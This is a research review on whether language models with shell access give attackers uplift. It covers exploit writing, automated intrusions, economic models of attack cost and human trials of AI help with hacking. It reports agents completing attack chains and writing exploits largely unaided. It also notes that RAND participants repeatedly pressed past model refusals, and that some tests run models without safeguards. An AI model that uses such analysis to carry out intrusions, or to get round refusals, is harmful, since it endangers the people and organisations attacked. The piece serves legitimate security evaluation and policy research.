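# Language models with shell access: evidence on automating cyber operations and on writing exploits

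## Shell access, uplift and the two kinds of help

A language model with shell access is an AI system that can operate a computer by typing commands. The shell is the program that passes typed commands to the operating system and prints the results. Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, so they can write commands. Once software connects a model to a shell, the model can search files, install and run programs, and connect to other machines.

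Much security work, lawful and criminal, consists of typing commands into a shell. A model can carry out known steps faster, more cheaply or against more computers than a person could. It can also help by writing new exploits, which are pieces of code that break into a particular program through a particular flaw. Faster use of known steps mostly hurts organisations that have neglected ordinary maintenance, while new exploits can reach even those that have kept up with it.

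### From chatbot to agent

When a chatbot suggests a command, the user has to run it and paste any error back into the chat. In an agent, the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. The token budget limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt, and therefore how long it can keep trying.

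Scores depend on these surroundings as well as on the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes how testers give agents direct shell access to bring out the most a model can do. Developers do this in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. They also test before adding safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to stop misuse), after adding them, and again close to release. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, which may be more than a customer can get out of it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's monitoring and account controls.

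### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an outsider can use to break its security. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, so an unchanged factory password counts. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of one such flaw in a particular system. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be difficult, and a programmer may find an error that crashes a program without ever finding a way to use it to control the machine.

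A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. After publication it becomes a known flaw, or "n-day", as TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* explains. Definitions differ slightly. NIST's entry *zero day attack* covers only previously unknown flaws, whereas Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in 2024 of recently discovered weaknesses for which the vendor had no immediate fix. That wording includes flaws the vendor knows about but has not yet fixed. Attackers can still use a flaw after publication, because a fix protects only the machines on which it is installed.

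Most attacks need more than an exploit. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares the means of attack, delivers them, triggers the exploit, installs malware to maintain access, opens a channel to control it, and then pursues the attack's goal. Such a sequence is called an attack chain. Real attackers skip stages (someone with a stolen password may not need an exploit) and return to earlier ones when an approach fails.

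Linking stages together is a separate skill from completing each one. The security company Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, an undated working draft on a private set of tests, distinguishes between single tasks, paths of several steps and whole campaigns. The draft's reason is that a model can do well on each task and still fail when it has to put them in order, choose between branches or recover from its own mistakes.

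### What uplift means

Uplift is the difference between what someone achieves with AI and what the same person would achieve without it. One person can't attempt the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers compare groups, preferably randomly assigned ones.

"Without AI" should not mean "without help". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the gain over what search engines, open documents and ordinary software already offer. A trial that took the web away from its control group would credit the model with everything a search engine could have done. They recommend three conditions: people alone with their usual tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their main measure is a ratio,

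U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone,

so that U = 1 means no gain and U = 5 a fivefold one. Where people alone score zero and people with AI do not, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag that the model has made someone newly capable.

The ratio U is useful but can mislead. A rise in the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent gives the same U as a rise from 10 to 30 per cent, although the second adds ten times as many successes for the same number of attempts. U can also be infinite by chance, because the control group happened to have no successes. If one in twenty unaided novices could do a task, a control group of twenty would still have no successes about 36 per cent of the time.

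Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. The paper says OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means changes in performance from one model version to the next, a measurement that involves no human.

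Even with the definition fixed, people conflate four questions that need different comparisons: whether the model can do the task alone, whether it helps a novice, whether it helps an expert, and whether it lowers the cost per target.

Two RAND studies had very different results. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models from 2025 and found mostly statistically insignificant gains in completing whole attack chains. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then ran a coding agent with newer models on the same challenges, and it solved each one in under an hour. The second study used both better models and an agent instead of a chatbot, so comparing the results doesn't show which change mattered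 more. The studies also measured different things, since the first tested how well people performed with AI help and the second tested an agent that worked with hardly any human involvement.

Once an agent can finish the whole job, what it can do alone is close to what it lets a novice do. The novice still has to install the agent, start it and keep it running, but Sperisen and colleagues think this is getting easier, partly because chatbots can help with the installation. For an expert, the same agent might make nothing new possible but still save a week of dull work. Irregular expects this pattern, with non-experts gaining abilities they lacked, junior practitioners gaining speed, experts getting through more work, and state teams building models into large operations. That is a reasonable guess, but Irregular offers it as a way to think about the threat and reports no measurements for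 it.

If a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the attempt itself, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. In an invented example, an expert costs $400 per target and succeeds four times in five, while an agent costs $2 per target and succeeds once in fifty. Each success then costs $500 with the expert and $100 with the agent, even though the agent is far worse at the task. This advantage holds only for an attacker who doesn't mind which targets are compromised. Against one chosen company, the agent has only a 2 per cent chance of success, and its failures may alert the defenders.

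### Automating operations and writing exploits

Automating operations means having AI carry out known steps of an intrusion or a security test, so that more gets done faster or with less labour. Exploit writing means producing working code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in a particular system. Others have made a similar distinction. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation in the United States, considers separately how AI can find, fix or exploit vulnerabilities and how it can augment operations through the scale that automation brings. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber risk, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

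Three cases test the distinction.

Suppose an attacker wants to log in to thousands of internet-connected devices whose owners have kept weak passwords, as investigators have seen attackers do with AI's help. The weak passwords are a vulnerability in the setup, but the attacker doesn't need to write an exploit. Simple scripts could try passwords long before language models existed, so the fair baseline is a person with a script. A model can also handle the variation between targets. Devices respond in different ways, some logins lead nowhere, and someone has to decide which of the rest deserve attention. This help is purely automation of operations, so cost per target is the natural measure of it.

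Exploit writing is at the other end. Suppose an attacker wants to break into a hardened program, one whose makers have added defences that keep errors from giving an intruder control, and nobody has published a way in. Someone has to find a flaw or understand a reported one, work out what it permits, and write code that works reliably despite the defences. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a zero-day can take experts months. Running more copies of an old procedure does not help, because none exists, so the main question is whether the model can write the exploit at all.

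A published exploit that needs small changes falls between these two. A researcher has found the flaw and posted working code, and the maker has issued a fix that many machines still lack. But the code was written for a slightly different version or configuration, so it fails on the attacker's target until someone adapts it. Adapting it fits both definitions. The attacker is carrying out a known step, since the flaw and the technique are known, but is also writing an exploit in the literal sense of the definition, since no working code existed for that particular system.

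How much of each kind of help the model gives depends on the change. Correcting a setting is close to clerical work, but adapting the code to a defence that the original never faced may demand most of the understanding that went into writing it. It also depends on who is asking, since an expert saves an afternoon while a novice may succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Sperisen and colleagues emphasise that unskilled attackers used to need code prepared by better programmers even for known flaws, whereas an agent can now produce and run it on demand. A result on adapting existing code can therefore show a large gain for novices without showing that the model can break into a hardened program.

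Exploit writing can itself become easy and plentiful, so the split between "throughput" and "capability" uplift does not mean that operations are only a matter of scale and exploit writing only a matter of skill. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on a warning that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, prepared in November 2026. According to the warning, the risk comes from the scale at which attackers can now discover and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities, and AI has not invented new ways to attack. Part of that scale is the volume of exploits. Exploit writing also does not require a zero-day. A known flaw with no public exploit calls for new code, while an attacker who buys and runs a finished zero-day exploit has not done any exploit writing.

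### Dual use, and what the evidence can show

Each of the three cases also describes routine work for someone who has permission. The NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018) defines a penetration test as an authorised test that looks for security weaknesses so that they can be fixed. Testers try weak passwords, adapt published exploits and sometimes write new ones to prove that a flaw is serious. Defenders use models in the same way. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used frontier models to look for faulty settings on their own research platform.

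Most tests in this field therefore measure dual-use ability. AISI describes its cyber tests as a way to understand how models could serve defence as well as offence. A high score on exploit writing does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because that depends on who has access to the model, who looks for flaws first and how quickly owners install fixes. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own result has this limit, since they tested only attack and did not measure any help AI gives defenders.

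There are several kinds of public evidence. Theoretical models of attacks can show where AI help would matter, but errors in the estimates they use carry through to their results. Randomised trials with people come closest to measuring uplift, though according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a single trial is informative about only one configuration of model, task and participants. Laboratory tests mostly measure what a model can do alone. Some ask for a working exploit or set capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The Frontier Model Forum points out that capture-the-flag tasks give the model a clear goal, that published solutions may have been in its training data, and that ranges may lack defenders.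 To track progress, researchers convert scores into a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI could not calculate one for the newest models it tested without a cap on tokens, because they succeeded too often on its tasks. Investigations of real attacks show that something happened, but they have no control group and cover only what somebody noticed. Investigators also leave gaps in what they share, which is the starting point of the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026). Counts of vulnerabilities, and of those exploited, cover far more of the world, but many factors affect them at once. Governments and AI developers can also draw on material that outsiders never see. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* uses classified intelligence as well as industry,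 academic and open sources, so its readers have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

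## Models of where AI help should matter most

Nobody has the time or money to test a model's help at every stage of every kind of attack, so researchers have tried to predict which stages matter most. Their reasoning is mostly economic. An attack takes time, money and skill, and AI should matter most where needing less of these changes who can attack, how often they attack, or which victims are worth attacking.

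### Google DeepMind's framework

The 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind starts from three risks. "Capability uplift" gives people skills they lacked, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. "Throughput uplift" increases the scale and speed of attacks. The third risk is that autonomous systems will create new threats, for example by studying targets and deceiving people with little human direction. Autonomy is arguably a route to the other two rather than a separate kind of help. An agent working alone increases throughput when it repeats known steps, and it increases capability when it does something its operator could not.

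Their central argument is about cost:

1. Advanced attacks contain stages that take a great deal of time, money or expertise, such as finding a new flaw.
2. The cost of these stages has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups.
3. AI may make some of these stages much cheaper.
4. So AI matters most where it cuts the cost of a stage that used to be expensive.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking how far AI lowers the cost of each stage in a set of typical cyberattacks. To choose the set, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real incidents, and favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They chose seven patterns, including phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a system with traffic) and zero-day attacks. Because likely benefit from AI was one of the criteria, the set can show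 where AI might help but not how much it helps cybercrime on average.

To find bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would cost a colleague of median skill, working without AI, to repeat thirteen major attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of an attack's total resources. Preparing the means of attack, which includes building malware and any exploit, took about 36 per cent of the cost on average. Studying the target took about 19 per cent, and triggering the exploit only about 10 per cent.

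These estimates come from one company's staff, who chose the attacks for their exceptional impact. The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 alone raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. A thief who logs in with a stolen password would have very different costs.

### Targets times success rate

A simple sum shows how automation and exploit skill can each add victims:

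successes = targets tried × success rate.

An attacker who tries 1,000 targets and gets into 1 per cent of them has 10 successes. If AI lets the attacker try 10,000 targets at the same success rate, the total is 100. A better exploit that raises the success rate to 10 per cent on the original 1,000 targets also gives 100, but the victims differ. Automation finds more organisations with the same weakness, while a better exploit gets into some that would otherwise have been secure. An attacker with both kinds of help has 1,000 successes, because the gains multiply. In practice, the success rate would probably fall as the attacker tried more targets, since easy targets run out and more attempts prompt owners to install fixes.

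Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this calculation to four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They built nine attack scenarios and estimated how each factor would change as models scored better on two security benchmarks. The AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. No single factor accounted for most of the rise, so by their estimates AI increases both the number and the quality of attacks. But the inputs are opinions, from nine human experts for one scenario and from language models simulating experts for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

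The sum also needs care when an attacker makes many attempts on the same target. As Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out, a worm or botnet repeats one technique, so a defence that stops it once will usually stop it every time. AI could make each attempt different. Suppose a target has n layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p, and the attacker makes N independent attempts. The chance of at least one break-in is then

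L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

In one of Lohn's cases, an attacker faces ten weak defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time, so about one attempt in 4,600 gets past all ten. If AI multiplied the number of attempts by a thousand, about eight more defences of the same quality would cancel the increase. Lohn finds this encouraging because a modest number of extra layers offsets an enormous number of attacks. However, eight more layers would be a lot for a small company to add, and the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently.

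It also assumes that the attacker learns nothing. Lohn's second model instead assumes that once an attacker has beaten a defence, it stays beaten. The expected number of failed attempts before all the defences fall is then only n(1 − p)/p, or about 13 for the same ten defences. The target's protection now depends on the chance of noticing the attacker during those failures. For a well-defended target, then, the number of attempts an agent can make may matter less than whether it can learn from them unnoticed.

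### The speed of the whole attack

A second sum concerns time. Suppose one stage takes a share f of the work and AI makes that stage s times faster, leaving everything else alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Making one stage ten times faster (s = 10) makes the whole attack 3.6 times faster if that stage takes 80 per cent of the work, but only 1.2 times faster if it takes 20 per cent. Even if the stage took no time at all, the attack would be 5 times faster in the first case and 1.25 times faster in the second. This formula, known as Amdahl's law, applies to any serial work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses it to explain why generating chip designs much faster need not make chip projects much faster.

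The formula works for cost as well as time, so it can be applied to the cost shares that Rodriguez and colleagues collected. Preparation makes up 36 per cent of the cost of the average attack in their survey. If AI made that stage free, the total cost would fall by a factor of about 1.6. If it made studying the target free too, the factor would be about 2.2. These savings are useful, but hardly a collapse in cost for a government that could already afford the attack.

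Some stages of an attack cannot go much faster, however good the model is. Lohn notes that phishing has to wait for people to respond, that files copy at the speed of the network, and that attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alerts. *Between Spark and Silicon* cautions, however, that real workflows are not serial and that AI may speed up several stages at once.

An attacker may also care more about completing more attacks than about finishing one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work in general, distinguishes solving a fixed problem faster from handling more routine problems in the same time. Phetmanee (2026), in *Constraint Migration*, models security work as a pipeline whose throughput equals the capacity of its slowest stage, and proves that throughput rises only if every stage tied for slowest improves. Suppose an attacker has a steady stream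 of targets and three stages that can handle three, one and four targets a day. The attacker gets through one a day. Making the first stage ten times faster doesn't change that, but making the second ten times faster raises the total to three, because the first stage is then the slowest.

### Stages that act as gates

These speed-up calculations assume that the attacker could eventually finish without AI, which is often false. Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 hours, five of which go to writing the exploit. By Amdahl's law, help with the exploit can speed up the expert's attack by a factor of at most about 1.05. A novice might manage the other work slowly but never write the exploit, so the same help makes an impossible attack possible. For that novice, the benefit should be measured by the change in the chance of finishing rather than by time saved, because without help the novice would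 never finish.

Vauda's *Failure got cheap*, a 2026 essay on the economics of AI attacks, expresses this as a chain of probabilities. The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of clearing each step, so if one of them is zero, no number of attempts will help. Vauda takes one model's record of 0 successes in 41 attempts at a hard exploit task to mean that its chance is zero, but 41 failures are too few to show that. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success would fail 41 times in a row about one time in eight, and a 5 per cent chance is enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

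Whether a stage blocks an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill and money, since a specialist can write an exploit that a novice cannot, and a rich gang can buy one. The share of work a stage takes is therefore a poor guide to how many new people could carry out attacks if AI did that stage for them.

### Why exploit writing may suit automation

If the difficulty of writing exploits holds back many attackers, it matters whether AI is likely to remove that difficulty. The security researcher Sean Heelan argued that it is in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026). He calls a task "industrialised" when the number of tokens an organisation can spend, rather than the number of hackers it employs, limits how much of the task it can do. He thinks a task must meet two conditions for this to happen. First, an agent must be able to search for solutions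 without human help, with suitable tools and enough competence that more searching covers more ground. Second, a machine must be able to check each proposed solution quickly and accurately.

Exploit writing meets both conditions unusually well. A researcher can set up a copy of the target program on an isolated computer and let the agent keep trying until the budget runs out. The results are easy to check without anyone judging their quality, because an exploit works if it makes the program do something it should not be able to do.

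Heelan tested the argument on QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript code. He asked agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in it, in six scenarios with different goals and protections. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour, and a run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30 at the token limit. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including parallel attempts. Less than a year earlier, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on only about 6 per cent of exploitation tasks. The gap does not measure progress, because the tests used different tasks and Rodriguez and colleagues allowed only 30 commands per challenge, but it does undercut their conclusion that models mainly added speed and scale.

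Heelan points out that QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code in a major browser's JavaScript engine, so success there does not guarantee success against Chrome or Firefox. Later exploit benchmarks used harder targets. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a March 2026 essay by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, reaches a similar conclusion for similar reasons: models have already learned the documented kinds of flaw, attempts either work or fail, and agents never get bored. The veteran researchers Ptacek consulted agreed with the direction of the forecast but not all of it. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even once flaws became easy to find. Another pointed out that experts have never written down many of their techniques, so models may not have learned them.

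Heelan is less confident about operations on live networks. Once inside a victim's network, an intruder has to move between machines, keep access and steal data while defenders may be watching. An AI agent cannot work out the whole solution on an isolated copy beforehand, and if one wrong action permanently locks it out, using more tokens will not give it more attempts. Heelan suggests watching whether AI automates the work of engineers who keep companies' online services running, because they can also make mistakes they cannot undo, such as deleting a live database. He knew of no company that had fully automated this work, and thinks that if general-purpose models learn to do it, they could probably do much of an intruder's work as well.

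The distinction matters less to an attacker who will take any victim. So automation on live networks should appear first in indiscriminate attacks on badly defended systems, where mistakes have few consequences for the attacker.

Even very cheap exploits might not lead to many more attacks. In the 2026 essay *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, and that most already succeed with simple phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws, so more exploits would not change much for them. He notes that cheap AI text, voices and faked video have been available for some time without causing the flood of fraud and misinformation that many predicted. One reader replied that losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but those totals do not show how much of the rise is due to AI. Saxe's argument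 is strong for common criminals but weaker for groups that are short of exploits, and he leaves open how many such groups there are and what they would do with more.

### Cheap tailoring

Attackers have traditionally had to choose between reaching many people and putting effort into each one. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) explains why. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for every victim, so it reaches far fewer people and pays only if they are worth much more than average. Most people are not, which helps explain why so many escape harm despite careless security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally unlock a bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost an attacker far more than the names could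 bring in.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could end this trade-off, because they can read and respond to each victim's circumstances without a person's time. The paper considers attackers who want money, and uses a deliberately simple equation:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

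The last term explains why attackers concentrate on popular software. In a hypothetical example, an exploit costs $50,000 to develop and earns $10 per victim, so the attacker needs 5,000 victims to break even. A program with 1,000 users is not worth attacking, even if it is badly written. If AI cuts the development cost to $500, 50 victims are enough. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect attackers to turn to the "long tail" of programs with few users, which neither attackers nor honest researchers have examined much. Ptacek likewise thinks that a shortage of expert attention has protected unglamorous equipment, including much of what regional banks and hospitals run.

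Tailoring affects the first term, profit per exploit. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and makes much the same demand of each. A model could look through each victim's files for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. Suppose this search would raise the expected payment by $20. If a human needs $100 worth of time to do it, the attacker loses $80 per victim, but if a model does it for $2, the attacker gains $18. Attackers can tailor demands to millions of people as long as the extra income per victim exceeds the model's cost.

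In 2025, language models were usually too expensive for attackers to use to search large email archives or little-used software for things to exploit. Carlini and colleagues ran models over the Enron emails, a public archive of about half a million messages from the bankrupt energy company. One model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanner, but cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the scanner. Searching the whole archive for compromising personal information would have cost several thousand dollars with the only model that did it reliably. The researchers also had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which they confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw before the cost of checking, which they judged too expensive to be worthwhile for an attacker. Their argument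 that such attacks will become worthwhile depends on prices falling. They note that a small OpenAI model already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price.

Vauda argues that the equation leaves out the number of attempts an attacker can afford. When attempts cost a few dollars each, an attacker can try everything, so choosing targets carefully matters less. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that if a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. That holds only when failures are harmless to the attacker, but a clumsy attempt may lead the software's maker to fix the flaw for everyone.

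Collecting the money is a more serious difficulty. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews earlier research on criminal businesses and finds that attacks are cheap to start and easy to expand, but making money from them is hard. In one study of spam, a few banks processed the vast majority of purchases. If payment is the slowest stage, then under Phetmanee's model better tailoring does not increase the number of victims who end up paying. This objection is strongest for fraud that relies on banks and weaker for extortion paid in cryptocurrency, which Carlini and colleagues cite as a technology that has already made illicit payments easier.

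By early 2026, criminals had also shown little sign of behaving as the theory predicts. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI use in cybercrime communities, found almost no discussion of using coding assistants or agents to expand most existing kinds of crime. The few uses of real automation were mostly in areas that criminals had already automated. People who had found a profitable method might keep quiet about it, but widespread adoption would be hard to hide.

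### Predictions that evidence can test

If Heelan is right, agents should keep getting better at writing exploits as they get more tokens, and should continue to succeed at this more often than they do on live networks. Simulated networks without defenders are a poor test of this, because a wrong move there has little consequence for the agent. A better test would compare exploit tasks with networks where defenders can detect and remove the agent. If agents improve equally fast on both, his distinction has little practical importance.

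Amdahl's law implies that experts given AI should save time roughly in proportion to the share of the work it takes over. The argument about gates implies that more novices should finish, even if they are slow. Progress on complete attacks should be uneven, because a model can get better at most stages for months while finishing few additional attacks, then suddenly finish many more when it gets past the last stage that had been stopping it.

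If a lack of exploits has been holding attackers back, making exploits easier to write should lead them to use more newly published flaws, and sooner. Groups that never had zero-days should also begin to obtain them. If Saxe is right, the number of known flaws could rise sharply with little change in the number that attackers use. Exploit prices are another way to test the effect of AI. Vauda cites an exploit buyer offering up to $7 million in 2026 for a complete way into an iPhone. Such offers should fall if AI makes exploits for hardened products plentiful, although an advertised maximum may lag behind what buyers pay.

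If Carlini and colleagues are right, attacks on software with few users should increase, and extortion demands should vary more with what the attacker found on each victim's computer. Investigators can look for both, but tailored demands will be difficult to count. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing, concludes that existing figures cannot reliably show whether phishing is becoming more or less targeted, partly because some are based on complaints and others on confirmed incidents. A patient human could also write a clearly tailored demand, so investigators would usually need the attacker's own records to establish that a model wrote it.

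## Trials with human participants

Early public trials of AI help with hacking gave people chatbots and found small or uncertain gains. A trial published in November 2026 gave professionals an agent and found large gains. The difference cannot be attributed to better models alone, because the form of the help and the way researchers scored success also changed.

### Meta's study of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped 62 of its employees break into computers. Half were experts in offensive security and half were technical staff from other fields. Each had an hour to take over a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour to take over another using both the search engine and the model. The model ran in a chat window with no connection to either machine, so participants copied text back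 and forth.

The researchers divided each break-in into four phases, from finding out which services the target was running to gaining full control of it. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, a rise of 22 per cent. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference). No novice completed all four phases, even with the model.

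All participants worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Practice from the first hour could have improved their results in the second, making the model seem more helpful than it was. Some of the model's help could also have been hidden if participants hurried because they had a meeting afterwards. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine came first, but this only balances differences in difficulty between the machines, not the effects of practice or hurry. One participant also reported waiting for the model's long answers to finish because they thought observers would want to see them.

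Participants were poor judges of how much the model helped them. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with it, but participants' ratings of its help barely correlated with the time they saved. Surveys that ask security staff whether AI makes them faster therefore deserve some suspicion.

### RAND's randomised trial

In a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND avoided the problem of order by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack chains, with eight hours to work on them. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The institute wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so RAND sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to technical users,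 some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Those with AI used chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither the speed gains nor most of the gains in completing whole chains were statistically significant.

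RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but an invented example shows how uncertain an 18-point gain can be. If 8 of 40 novices finished without AI and 15 of 40 finished with it, the gain would be 17.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to 37 points. Those data would be consistent with a chatbot that makes no difference or one that nearly triples the number of novices who finish. The gap between RAND's novices and its technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in two estimates. Aguirre and colleagues call it limited evidence that AI narrows differences in skill, as other studies have found, and it supports little more than that.

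A trial of this size would often find no significant difference even if AI helped. With 78 people in each group, if access to a chatbot raised the completion rate from 30 to 40 per cent, the trial would detect the difference only about one time in four. It would miss even a rise from 30 to 50 per cent about one time in four. RAND's results make it very unlikely that the chatbots of 2025 let most novices carry out difficult attacks, since almost everyone failed at those. The results don't rule out smaller gains, which could still add up to many attacks if many people tried.

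If one late stage of the harder chains stopped almost all participants, completion rates would not reflect any help they got with the earlier stages. This is a practical reason to follow Aguirre and colleagues' advice to focus measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

Novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Novices who would otherwise have given up early may carry on for hours when they have a chatbot to ask, so Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

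Safeguards affected the results too. Models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made participants less efficient, so models without safeguards, like the one Meta used, might have helped more.

The summary does not separate network tasks from exploitation tasks, so its main results cannot show whether the chatbots helped people more with carrying out known steps or with writing exploits.

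### Why finishing times can mislead

RAND's speed figures compare only the participants who finished. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in the two groups may not be alike.

Suppose each group contains ten strong novices and ten weak ones. Without AI, the strong novices finish in four hours and the weak ones never finish. With AI, the strong ones finish in three hours and the weak ones in seven. Everyone does better with AI, yet the average time among finishers rises from four hours to five. The opposite error can occur if the chatbot misleads slower participants and they run out of time. Only the fast ones are then counted, so the chatbot appears to save time when it did not. RAND's ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 could therefore be too low or too high.

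A better comparison includes every participant and measures what share of each group has finished by each hour. Wan and colleagues tested their results this way using survival analysis, which treats anyone who has not finished when time runs out as still working. However, their estimate that the model saved novices 9 minutes and 12 seconds per phase comes only from people who reached the same checkpoint both with and without it. It leaves out any phase that a novice could complete only with the model's help, which is the kind of gain that matters most for new attackers.

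In a large hacking competition in November 2025, the measured advantage of teams using AI agents depended heavily on which teams were counted. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing from Hack The Box, which ran the event, compares 120 of these teams with 958 human teams on 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all active teams, but only 70 per cent higher among teams that had solved at least one challenge. If both figures are averages of the same measure, AI teams were about 1.9 times as likely to solve at least one challenge (3.2 ÷ 1.7), and counting only successful teams hides that part of the advantage. The reported speed advantage also varied, from 1.4 times faster across all teams to 4.1 times among elite teams. These figures don't measure uplift, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may have been stronger to begin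 with. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it may have a commercial interest in how employers read the results.

### The same challenges, with an agent

In June 2026, RAND published a retest of the challenges that most of its participants had failed. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Anthropic's coding agent, running the company's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, with plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The agent needed less than an hour even for those that almost nobody had completed in eight hours with a chatbot, and model usage cost less than $20 for the whole set. The researchers supervised the agent lightly, mostly to deal with hung processes.

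The retest had no randomised human arm, so RAND's researchers, rather than novices, had to notice when the agent was stuck and decide whether to believe its reports of success. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution. Working without these advantages seems a small obstacle for novices compared with eight hours of failed hacking, and Sperisen and colleagues are probably close to right that anyone able to install the agent could now solve the challenges. But how many novices would get that far is still a guess.

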